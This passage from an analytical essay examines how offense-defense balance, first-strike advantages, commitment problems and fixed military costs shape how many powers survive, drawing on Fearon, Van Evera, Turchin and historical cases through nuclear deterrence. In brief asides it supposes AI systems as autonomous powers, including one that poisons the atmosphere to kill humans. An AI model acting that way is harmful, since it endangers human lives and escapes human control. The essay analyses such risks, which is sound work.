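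An advantage for defense thus raises the lead a power needs before an attack is worth the risk. Decisiveness determines how fast the attacker's prospects improve as its lead grows and, in Hirshleifer's model, whether fighting makes the lead larger or smaller. Easy defense is most likely to let many powers last when decisiveness is also low. If decisiveness is high, many powers can last only if none ever gets far ahead, and one might get far ahead through economic growth alone.

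AI could change decisiveness even if attacks stayed as hard on average as before. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work that derives the ratio formula from random performance in battle, where a higher m means less luck. Much of the luck in war comes from confused orders, bad information and exhausted troops. If AI systems reduce these on both sides, the stronger side will win more reliably. This is speculative, and untested weapons might add more luck than better planning removes.

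### The level of arms that keeps the peace

The economic models overpredict military spending in ordinary peacetime. With m = 1, two equal powers in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model spend half their resources on weapons. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury 2025) reports that the global average for defense spending in 2022 was 2.3 percent of GDP, and even in the Middle East and North Africa it was 4.6 percent. The model yields 2.3 percent only if m is about 0.02, which means that doubling one's forces improves the odds of victory by less than 2 percent. It is hard to believe that force matters so little, so governments probably hold their spending well below the level that all-out competition would produce.

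Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attack and take territory, and influence how they settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but if one state's arms fall too low, the other will prefer to attack. Fearon calls this limit a "war constraint".

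In this model, arming for deterrence makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for it. Suppose a state has an income of 100 and spends 10 on arms, so peace leaves it 90. It could instead gamble on a war to eliminate its rival, after which it would need fewer weapons. If that gamble is worth 70 on average, the state prefers peace. But if its arms spending rises to 40, peace leaves it only 60, and the gamble becomes the better option. Its rival must then arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too.

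Fearon stresses that, unlike in the usual security dilemma, neither state in this example has to be unsure of the other's intentions. Better information about a rival's goals would therefore not remove the whole cost of anarchy.

A strong defensive advantage helps because a small force is then enough to deter attack, so both states can spend little on arms and have more to enjoy in peace. For this reason, Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, ranks a high defensive advantage as the best case for the states' welfare. But two AI powers that were perfectly safe from conquest might still build large forces to get their way over trade, orbits or access to minerals.

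Fearon's model and the simplest versions of the others have only two states, so weaker powers cannot combine against a leader. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* suggests that once states are roughly equal in power, they form alliances and counter-alliances that keep them so. It gives the Italic League of 1454 and the Congress of Vienna as examples of the fairly peaceful periods that can follow. It also says hegemony might last under the right circumstances. If both arrangements can last, the number of powers that survive may depend on which comes first as well as on the technology.

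### Whether AI-run forces would fight as one

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor with one purpose, but real armies consist of people who would mostly prefer to let others fight. If a member of a group of 100 gives up 1 unit to win 50 for the group, and the group divides its gains equally, that member receives only half a unit. The member will therefore hold back, even though the group would gain a great deal. In a group of ten, the member would receive 5 units for the same effort and would fight. Large groups can therefore have trouble turning their size into force.

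Hirshleifer found that a mixture of fighting and production breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes one. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) accounts for free-riding within each group and finds that groups can continue to fight and produce even when decisiveness is above one and each member needs a high income.

Decisiveness still matters in Hausken's analysis. As it rises, the balance between groups gradually becomes easier to upset, and fewer groups can survive. He also finds that more groups can survive when fighting is costly, which loosely fits the claim about defense. But costly fighting also makes the balance easier to upset, as do equal group sizes. The result about equal sizes is awkward for the traditional argument, since Jervis expected defense to keep the peace most reliably among states of roughly equal size.

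AI could remove the free-riding. In an army of identical AI systems trained to pursue their owner's goals, no member would want to avoid fighting. Each copy would sacrifice itself if doing so helped the whole, and a force of a million might act with as much unity as a force of ten. Hausken's reason for expecting many groups to survive would then no longer hold, and Hirshleifer's threshold at m = 1 would apply better to AI-run forces than to human ones.

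This assumes that the systems share one purpose. Copies that learn from different experiences might develop different goals, and a coalition of systems from several developers could have the same trouble as any alliance. Free-riding also occurs outside combat. Taxpayers, firms and ministries would still disagree about who should pay for the machines, at least as long as the power consisted partly of people.

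Better internal discipline could even reduce the number of powers without a war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that conflict over a resource becomes less severe when people join groups. One group containing everyone would end the fighting between groups, but it is generally inefficient as long as managing disputes inside a group takes resources. If AI could manage those disputes with very few resources, one of the main economic reasons for having several groups would weaken, and powers that were quite safe from conquest might still choose to merge.

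The income condition is harder to apply. A human society needs food, housing and much else before it can spend anything on defense, while an AI system that only had to continue existing could run on very little hardware, so a fixed stock of resources could support far more AI powers than human ones. But a system that has to keep up with its strongest rivals needs more resources, and if the amount required keeps rising, the number of powers that have enough could fall even if none is attacked.

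## Why an advantage for offense leads to preemption or conquest

When attack is easy, war can reduce the number of powers in three ways. A power may attack preemptively, because it thinks its rival is about to attack and striking first carries an advantage. It may attack preventively, because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Or it may attack to gain from conquest, and then use what it has captured to attack again. The offense-defense balance affects all three, but a preventive war can break out even when defense is fairly strong.

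### Preemptive attack

War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise have shared. If both governments know roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division in advance and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational leaders would still fight. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement that both prefer to war.

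He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Nor can they build trust by each cooperating for as long as the other does, as people who deal with each other repeatedly often can, because whoever is betrayed first may not be alive to retaliate.

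Fearon turns this into a condition for peace. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. Write pF for A's chance of winning if A strikes first, pS for A's chance if B strikes first, and cA and cB for what a war would cost each of them. In peace A has a share x and B has the rest. A will keep the peace only if its share is worth at least as much as attacking:

x ≥ pF − cA

B wins with probability 1 − pS when it strikes first, so B will keep the peace only if

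1 − x ≥ 1 − pS − cB

which is the same as x ≤ pS + cB. A share that satisfies both states exists only if

pF − pS ≤ cA + cB

In words, the advantage of striking first must not exceed the combined costs of war.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A's chance of winning all of it in a war is 0.7 if A strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and war does damage worth 0.15 to each side. Each side can then expect 0.55 from striking first and will accept nothing less. Satisfying both would take 1.1, so no division is stable. This happens because the advantage of striking first, 0.4, is larger than the combined damage, 0.3. An even split would give each side 0.5, while each could expect only 0.35 if both attacked at once with even chances. Both would therefore sign an agreement to split evenly if somebody could enforce it, but without enforcement each would do better by breaking it first.

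Now suppose the attacker is at a slight disadvantage, so A's chance of winning is 0.45 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. A first strike is then worth only 0.30 to either side, and any division that gives each at least that much will hold.

Peace can also survive a moderate first-strike advantage. Suppose each side has a 0.6 chance of winning if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, and war costs each side 0.15. Each then needs a share of at least 0.45 to prefer peace, so A's share can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. That range is narrow, so peace could fail if the two disagree about who is stronger. Peace also depends on war being costly. If machines did most of the fighting and war cost each side only 0.05, each would need at least 0.55, and no division could satisfy both.

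Van Evera explains why first-strike advantages tend to be larger when the offense-defense balance is low, meaning that conquest takes a smaller numerical advantage. A surprise attack might destroy so many weapons that an attacker outnumbered two to one now outnumbers its victim two to one. If conquest takes a 3:1 advantage, the attacker still can't conquer its victim. If 1.5:1 is enough, an attacker that would probably have been conquered before the strike can now probably conquer its victim.

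Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every peaceful division. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of moving first, he finds no sign that they thought war was inevitable for this reason. They had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable agreements, which makes secrecy, bluffing and disputes over things that are hard to divide more dangerous. This seems right for 1914, but it is less reassuring about a new technology, because a power that learned to disable a rival's forces within an hour would create an advantage that nobody had lived with before.

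### Preventive attack

Before the First World War, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. In Fearon's account, they had reason to worry even if they did not expect a Russian invasion, because a stronger Russia could follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have to put up with it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it was still weak, but everyone could see that it would have good reason to break the promise once it was stronger.

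This is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but at least one will have an incentive to break it, and no authority can enforce it. War can result even if neither side is greedy or uncertain about the other's motives.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such a problem leads to fighting. One side will attack now if the other's power will grow by more than the surplus from peace before the two can bargain again. That surplus is everything there is to share minus the sum of what each side could secure by force.

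For example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, and a declining power would have a 60 percent chance of winning it today but only a 30 percent chance next year. If the declining power fights today, it can expect 60 percent of the remaining four fifths, or 48 percent of the original total. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 56 percent from a war and will insist on at least that much, leaving the declining power at most 44 percent. The rival could offer it everything this year, but if the declining power cares enough about the future, one good year does not make up for a permanent loss, so it attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 40 percent, waiting would leave it with 52 percent, and it would not attack. In this example, the declining power attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points.

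A decline in a state's relative power is less dangerous if it takes fifty years than if it happens quickly, because the rising power can offer good terms for most of that time. Fast AI progress could make a decline of the same size happen much sooner. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, a small lead in research might become a large military lead within months. The leader would have very little time to compensate its rivals and no way to guarantee that it would keep its promises once it was stronger.

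*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. The post calls such a war preemptive, although an attack meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead would be preventive in the sense used here. The attacker would only have to believe that its rival was going to pull ahead. A government that overestimated AI might therefore start a war over a lead that would never have appeared, and one that dismissed the technology might not act until it was too late to stop its rival.

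None of this requires attack to be easier than defense. The balance still matters, because a state with strong defenses has less to fear from a rival's growth. Van Evera adds that strong defenses make a preventive attack likely to fail.

Defenses help less if the declining power fears something other than invasion. Fearon cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain great bargaining power. If every other economy depended on an AI leader's systems, that leader might have similar bargaining power even while everyone's borders remained secure.

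A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. AI models are easier to share than provinces, because copying a model takes little effort and leaves the original intact. But the rising power would give up its lead, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it had kept a better model for itself.

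The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that in July 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders readier to risk a war but did not cause the war alone, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

### How one conquest leads to another

Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, including greater rewards for striking first and stronger motives for preventive war. He also argues that when conquest is easy, captured land and resources do more to help a state capture more, and even a small loss is harder to reverse. Even states that only want to be safe therefore want wider borders, and states resist one another's gains more fiercely. A state whose neighbors all reason this way has good grounds to expect an attack, which gives it another reason to expand.

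Small concessions become dangerous for the same reason. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

Diplomacy also suffers in Van Evera's account. States gain more from betrayal, so they break agreements more often and negotiate less. They hide their plans and forces, which leads others to misjudge them and makes arms limits hard to verify. They are quicker to seize what they want without warning, leaving others to accept it or fight. They also keep larger forces ready, because the first weeks of a war may decide it.

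These habits can make attack even easier. States buy offensive weapons because they work better than defensive ones. They follow reckless allies into war because they can't do without them. And they often can't save a weaker ally before an attacker overruns it.

With AI, a conqueror's gains might accumulate faster than they did in the past. Van Evera argues that since about 1800 cheap, mass-produced weapons have helped ordinary people resist occupiers. A conqueror would face no such resistance from a captured data center and could run its own systems on it almost immediately. But a defender might wreck its computers before losing them, as retreating armies used to destroy their railroads.

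### Coalitions against the leader

A simple example shows why the other powers might stop a conqueror and why timing matters. One power has 150 units of resources, and four others have 100 each. For simplicity, a winner suffers no losses and can use everything it captures.

If the balance is 3:1, the leader needs 300 units to conquer any other power, so it can't begin. If the balance is 1.5:1, it needs only 150, which it has. After one conquest it has 250 units, enough to take any one of the three remaining powers, but beating two together would take 300. If the others wait to ally until it has conquered a second power, it has 350 units and can beat the last two even together.

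At a balance of 1:2, a defensive alliance fails even earlier. A leader with 250 units would need only 150 to overrun all three remaining powers together. But two of them could also overrun the leader, since that would take 125. The result then depends mostly on who strikes first, so a coalition strong enough to stop the leader has the same reasons to attack preemptively as the leader does.

Van Evera accepts that easy offense gives states a reason to cooperate against an aggressor, since each knows that its neighbor's defeat could lead to its own. States that trust their defenses are less inclined to help a victim, so an aggressor can attack them one at a time. But he thinks the ways an offensive advantage reinforces itself outweigh this effect.

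In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1997 draft, Fearon suggests that governments after Napoleon understood how dangerous mass armies were and may have cooperated to keep the peace for that reason. If he is right, technology that favors offense could coincide with peace because everyone fears the technology.

A coalition against the leading AI power would need time to notice the danger, agree on a response and act. Europe's powers had years to combine against Napoleon. If an AI lead became decisive within months, other powers might still be arguing about whether the lead was real, and joining the leader might look safer than opposing it.

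### Whether easy offense makes leaders cautious

In his draft, Fearon also questions whether easy offense leads to more war. He judges the offense-defense balance by how wars turned out instead of by classifying weapons. He counts a period as favoring defense if wars between roughly equal opponents were long and indecisive, and as favoring offense if they were short and decisive. Using the political scientist Jack Levy's data on the great powers, he compares the period before the French Revolution with the century after Napoleon.

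| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths per war involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another. Frederick the Great wrote that a run of victories could win a prince little more than a small frontier town, or land that was not worth what it had cost. By Fearon's measure, defense was stronger then, but war was more frequent and usually bloodier.

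Fearon's explanation is that strong defenses make war safer for rulers, who can fight at the edges of their territory with little fear of losing the throne. Easy offense makes total victory and total defeat more likely. Fearon illustrates this with a ruler who values territory by the square root of the share he controls, so he fears losing territory more than he wants to gain the same amount. If war gives him everything or nothing with equal chances, he will accept any peace that leaves him at least a quarter of the region. If war can also end in a stalemate that leaves him half, and all three outcomes are equally likely, he will insist on about a third. He will therefore accept less to avoid the more decisive war, which leaves more room for agreement.

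Van Evera replies that the reasoning is sound but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers treating easy offense as a reason for caution. Fearon acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, because a change that made wars more decisive without helping attackers in particular would also shorten them. He also deliberately leaves some of the worst wars in the record out of the table, namely the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and the First World War, because they changed what people believed about offense and defense.

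Even if Fearon is right about the frequency of war, many powers may not survive. Four decisive wars in a century could eliminate more powers than twenty indecisive ones. Three of the four great-power wars in the later period, those of 1859, 1866 and 1870, helped to unify Italy and Germany, replacing many small states with two large ones, though the defeated great powers survived. Caution about starting wars also depends on who is in charge, and an AI system that did not care about its own survival might accept a gamble that would have deterred a king.

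### Welfare and the number of powers

R. Daniel Bressler, Trager and Allan Dafoe raise a different objection, that a large offensive advantage can be better for states than a moderate one. They extend Fearon's 2018 model of arming for deterrence to cases in which two identical states go to war. The loser then gets nothing, and the winner no longer needs an army. In their model, welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, lowest when offense has a moderate advantage, and higher again when offense has a large one.

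In a made-up example, two states each have an income of 100 a year. If defense has a large advantage, each can deter attack by spending 5 on arms, which leaves it 95. If neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, each must spend 40 and keeps 60. If offense has a large advantage, the two fight a short war, after which the winner has 180 a year and the loser has nothing. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected income before the war is 90, far more than the 60 it would keep if neither offense nor defense had a large advantage.

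Arms spending is highest when offense has an intermediate advantage, because additional forces then have the most effect on who wins. When offense has a very large advantage, being the attacker matters more than having the larger army, so states arm less and wars end sooner. According to Powell, President Eisenhower seems to have believed in 1953 that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether, in that case, it might be better to start the war at the most favorable moment.

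The improvement on the right-hand side of the U comes from eliminating one of the powers, so it does not strengthen the case for pluralism. The figure of 90 is an average of 180 and zero. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's historical examples follow the same pattern. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century until new weapons and military organization allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and a long peace followed. In China, the state of Qin conquered all its rivals in nine years. In both cases the benefits came from the end of anarchy, and the defeated states no longer existed to share them.

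Like Fearon's model, this one has no third state that could join a coalition. The paper also warns that leaders often expect quick victories but get long wars, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. It favors uniting states by federation, which would end the cost of arming against one another without a war.

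## Military technology and the size of states, from chariots to nuclear weapons

Qin's conquest of its rivals and the unification of Japan fit the claim that easy attack reduces the number of powers. But historians remember both cases because they ended in unification, so we can't use them to estimate how often easy attack leads to it. A fairer test would also include periods when defense became stronger and check whether small states survived then.

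New weapons can change both the ease of attack, which the offense-defense balance measures, and the fixed cost of competing, which is the least a power must spend to have a useful force. Suppose the states of a region have a combined income of 1,000, and each can spend at most a fifth of its income on arms. If the smallest useful force costs 2, a state needs an income of 10, and the region can support at most a hundred such states. If the smallest useful force costs 20, a state needs an income of 100, and the region can support at most ten. This is true even if the new weapons strongly favor defense, because a small state can't afford the defenses either.

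| | Low fixed cost | High fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is hard** | Many small powers can survive. | A few large powers can survive, and small ones need protection. |
| **Attack is easy** | Even small groups can do great damage, and power changes hands often. | A few rich powers absorb the rest. |

### Chariots and cavalry

Chariots spread through the Near East in the second millennium BCE, at first perhaps more because rulers wanted the prestige than because chariots won battles. Cavalry had a clearer military effect. From about 1000 BCE, nomads on the steppe north of the Black Sea and the Caspian began to fight on horseback with powerful bows, and over the next five centuries or so their methods spread east to the borders of China.

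Cavalry made it easy for nomads, who already raised horses, to raid rich farming states and escape. It helped the farmers much less, because the nomads had no towns to capture and could retreat deep into the steppe, where a farming state could not easily supply an army. Many states eventually gave the nomads luxury goods and trade concessions to stop the raids.

Farming states near the steppe also grew much larger. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, explains this as an arms race. The threat from nomads pushed farming societies to cooperate more closely and reorganize their armies, and the nomads formed confederations to keep extorting these stronger states. Examples include Persia and the Scythians, and Han China and the Xiongnu. In these cases easy attack led to larger states mainly because of how the victims responded, since the raiders did not conquer them. Some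 later nomads did conquer farming states, as the Mongols did in China.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The researchers assumed that the institutions that hold large societies together are a burden to maintain, and that societies keep them only under the pressure of war. In the simulation, societies with more of these institutions and more territory are more likely to win wars. Wars become more intense as military technology spreads from the steppe, and high ground is harder to conquer. The simulated map of large states explained 65 percent of the variance in the historical one. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16 percent.

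The fit is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about weapons than it seems. Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objects that the simulation's "military technology" could stand for anything that helps one society dominate another. He proposes a rival simulation in which the advantage starts in societies that were already complex in 1500 BCE, such as Egypt and Mesopotamia, and suspects that it would give the same results. He also thinks the use of elevation to represent how defensible land is tilts the results toward history, because it holds back states on the high plateaus of Central Asia and favors river valleys. Turchin's team replied that simplicity is a virtue in a model and that elevation predicted little by itself, but this doesn't answer the point about rival explanations. The drop to 16 percent shows that where the advantage starts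 matters, but it doesn't show that the advantage consisted of horses and bows.

The simulation also produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed and missed the sudden growth of the largest states after 600 BCE. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett 2022) presents a more detailed model that reproduces this growth and explains 73 percent of the variance. In this model, a state annexes a region if it can bring at least 20 percent more warriors there than the defender can. This threshold stays the same for all 3,000 years, but under pressure from the nomads, states become about twice as efficient at supplying warriors far from their base. The largest states quadruple in size within about two centuries, as they did in reality. States can therefore grow because their reach increases, even if the balance between attack and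 defense at the border stays the same.

All the largest empires in Bennett's model eventually fall to civil war. Their warrior class keeps growing after expansion stops, and it splits into factions when a region has nearly as many warriors as it can support. About 30 percent of all states in the model end this way, and rivals annex the rest. Bennett wrote the rule that triggers these civil wars, so the model doesn't prove that real empires fell for this reason, but it shows how a power too large for anyone to conquer might still break up.

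### Did large states produce the weapons?

*Rise of the War Machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tests whether large states went on to develop better weapons, using records of 46 military technologies in 373 societies from 35 parts of the world. A society's population, territory and quality of administration did not predict how advanced its weapons would be a century later, but world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the spread of iron and cavalry did. In the other direction, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) uses the same database to test 17 possible causes of social complexity, and finds the best support for farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

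Together these results are good evidence that weapons affected the size of ancient states more than the reverse. They are not conclusive, because something unmeasured could have caused both, and the data's time steps of a century are too long to show faster effects. They are also weak evidence about weapons that only a large state can develop. The atomic bomb required an enormous wartime research program, so in that case the state's size came before the weapon.

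Geography is harder to rule out. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* that how long people had farmed a place and how far it was from the steppe both help predict whether large states arose there. Distance from the steppe might matter because of cavalry, but it might also matter because of trade or open terrain. These explanations are difficult to tell apart because a place's distance from the steppe doesn't change over time.

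### Castles, cannon and the new fortresses

In medieval western Europe, a small garrison behind a castle's stone walls could hold out for months against a much larger army, which might run out of food or money first. This mainly helped lords and towns that were too weak to win an open battle, and many of them governed themselves with little interference from any king.

Castles are probably the best example of easy defense keeping many small powers alive. But lords built many of their castles after the Carolingian Empire had begun to break up, so weak central rule was a cause of castles as well as a result. Castles also helped conquerors. Edward I of England built a chain of them to hold Wales after he conquered it in the 1280s.

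By the middle of the fifteenth century, heavy cannon could knock down castle walls. A French army with good siege guns retook Normandy from the English in about a year, in 1449 and 1450, and Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Attack became easier, but only for rulers who could pay for heavy guns and the gunners, horses and powder they required. In *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, Bean (1973) argued that such changes in warfare raised the minimum size of a viable state. A minor lord could no longer rely on his castle, and he couldn't afford a siege train. Because cannon made attack easier and raised the fixed cost of competing at the same time, we cannot tell from this period which of the two reduced the number of states.

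In the early sixteenth century, Italian engineers began to build low, thick walls backed with earth, which absorbed cannon fire. Angled bastions stuck out from these walls so that defenders could shoot at anyone who approached. Sieges became slow again, and attack became harder. If the size of states depended only on the ease of attack, small states should have recovered.

Large states became far more dominant in Europe between 1500 and 1800. Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, write that Europe had hundreds of statelets and principalities in 1500 and only a handful of powerful, centralized states by 1800. This overstates the change, because most of the small German states still existed in 1800. Gennaioli and Voth emphasize the rising cost of war. Rulers of countries that were already fairly united could respond by building stronger tax systems, but rulers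 of divided countries found this much harder and fell behind.

The new fortresses gave good protection to states that could pay for both the walls and the soldiers to defend them. In the 1550s the small Italian republic of Siena began to build modern fortifications, spent so much on them that it had little left for an army, and surrendered in 1555 with many of the works unfinished. The Dutch Republic was also small, but it was rich, and its fortified towns helped it hold off Spain for decades.

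*War Did Make States* compares the borders of European states with records of their conflicts from 1490 to 1790 and concludes that war played a crucial role in their expansion. This supports Bean's general view that fighting made states larger, against scholars who doubt that war explains their growth at all and give more weight to economic change or peaceful bargaining. The paper doesn't show how much of the effect came from guns, since rulers also fought over inheritance and religion and might have expanded with older weapons.

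### Why Europe stayed divided

China and Europe had many of the same weapons but different numbers of states. Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunited most of the country after it broke up, whereas no ruler reunited Europe after the fall of Rome. Gunpowder spread from China to Europe, but it did not lead to a single European empire. Any effect military technology has on the size of states must therefore depend heavily on the region.

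The steppe may explain part of the difference. Northern China lay beside it and had to defend against nomads for most of its history, which gave its people a strong reason to unite. Much of western Europe was too far away for regular raids. But Bennett's model includes the steppe and the location of farmland, and it still produces a few very large empires across Europe after 500 CE. Bennett acknowledges that this is wrong and that some other difference between the regions must be missing from the model.

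Terrain could be part of what is missing. Mountains and seas divide Europe into several regions that each have enough good farmland to support a strong state, while northern China has one great plain. In Bennett's model, states don't want mountains or deserts. But the model divides the map into areas of about 25,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Sicily, so it can't represent a mountain pass or narrow strait that a small army could hold. Glaser and Kaufmann include such terrain in the offense-defense balance. By their definition, Europe's divisions would support the claim that easy defense preserves many powers, but they count against it if the balance is defined by technology alone.

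### Mass armies and railways

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell (1945) argued that, as a general rule, costly weapons lead to despotism, while cheap and simple ones give "the common people" a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as costly, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as cheap. Gunpowder belongs in both groups, because cannon were expensive and muskets were fairly cheap. One person could own a musket, which helped rebels and citizen militias, but only a government could pay for thousands of soldiers with muskets and the artillery to support them.

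The French Revolution made soldiers cheaper for governments that could call on their whole population. *How war created the nation state and yet could destroy it*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, counts this among the political changes that transformed warfare without a new weapon, and argues that it threatened the aristocratic states of the time. France's armies soon overran much of Europe. Napoleon and the German princes who sided with him abolished most of the small states of the Holy Roman Empire, and by 1815 Germany had about forty states instead of several hundred. This is one of the clearest cases of stronger offense leading directly to fewer powers.

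Railways then made it cheaper to move and supply large armies. They helped Prussia concentrate its forces quickly against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, in the wars that unified Germany. They also helped defenders, as in the First World War, so their overall effect on the offense-defense balance is unclear. They more clearly raised the fixed costs of being a great power, which now required a rail network and trained reserves as well as an army.

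The number of states in Europe nevertheless rose after 1918, when the defeat and collapse of several empires left room for new countries such as Poland and Czechoslovakia. Most of them could not have matched Germany or Russia in a war. The fixed cost of competing mainly limits how many great powers there can be. A small state can survive without paying it if a stronger one protects it, or if its neighbors would each rather leave it alone than let another take it. That protection can fail suddenly, as it did for Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Poland in 1939.

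### Nuclear weapons and Herz's forecast

Nuclear weapons made it far cheaper to destroy a city, but only for governments that could build them. *The Fate of the State* describes how the Second World War drew tens of thousands of scientists into military research, which produced radar, the jet engine and the atomic bomb. Orwell applied his rule to the bomb and, because it was so hard to make, expected "two or three monstrous super-states", each too strong to conquer and permanently hostile to the others. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty or caused a return to barbarism.

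Orwell was right that two superpowers would dominate the postwar decades without conquering each other, but smaller states didn't disappear into their empires. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, and most of the new members were former colonies. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Despite their expense, these weapons did little to hold the old empires together, because being able to destroy a colony is little help in governing it.

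Herz, who had named the security dilemma, reached a different conclusion in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He thought people accept the authority of whatever unit can protect them. Castles and city walls once protected small areas. After cannon made them useless, larger states protected their people with armies and fortresses along the frontier. Bombers and nuclear missiles could pass over any frontier, so Herz concluded that even the largest state could no longer protect its population and that the territorial state was in decline. He developed the argument in a book, *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959).

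States did not decline as Herz expected, and he retracted some of his earlier ideas in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). He was right that no state could reliably stop a nuclear attack, but states survived anyway, partly because of the fear of retaliation and partly because people want more from a state than protection from bombs. Herz and Orwell both went wrong by inferring the future number and kind of states mainly from one weapon.

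The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and faced no serious threat of invasion. Weapons that could deter foreign enemies were no use in settling its economic and national conflicts.

### Does the balance really change?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts the assumption behind the historical cases that new technology can shift the balance a good deal. He points out that the share of the world's population that died in war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. His tentative explanation is that an invader must also defend what it takes, so a weapon that makes invasion easier also makes the invader's gains easier to lose.

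*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* adds that defenders respond to new threats. If drones costing $10,000 could sink an aircraft carrier worth $10 billion, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved. The more a new weapon threatens, the more it is worth spending to defend against it. Sixteenth-century fortresses fit this argument well, but Siena shows that a small state may be unable to afford a countermeasure even when it is worth the price.

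O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war do not measure the balance. A worldwide death figure cannot capture a ratio that differs between pairs of opponents, and long wars fought behind strong defenses can raise the figure. He is right, and the cases above also include changes, such as the fall of castles to cannon, that are too clear for a flat trend in deaths to outweigh. He also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, although a commenter pointed out that this may only mean that more of the world now fights at the same time.

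O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This is good evidence of consolidation, but no better than deaths as a measure of how easy it is to attack. States also grow because the fixed cost of competing rises, because their reach improves, or because they settle thinly populated land, as Canada did. Measuring by the number of states would also make the claim about pluralism circular.

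His other objections matter more for AI. An AI system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, for example, humans would die but the machines might not, so Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend would no longer apply. O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough, even if the old balance later returns. For instance, a lord who lost his land to cannon in 1450 was not helped by the better walls that engineers designed seventy years later.

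## Deterrence: stability where defense is impossible

Nuclear-armed states are the main counterexample to the claim that many powers can last only where defense is easier than attack. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nobody has a defense against nuclear missiles comparable to the better walls that engineers eventually built against cannon, yet none of the nine nuclear-armed states has conquered another. Some of them have fought, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but only over stretches of border.

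### Second-strike forces

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs whatever the attacker could gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike forces, weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines. Russia and China use submarines too, along with mobile missiles on large trucks, and the United States divides its weapons among submarines, bombers and underground silos.

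An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose its victim has 300 missiles, and it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

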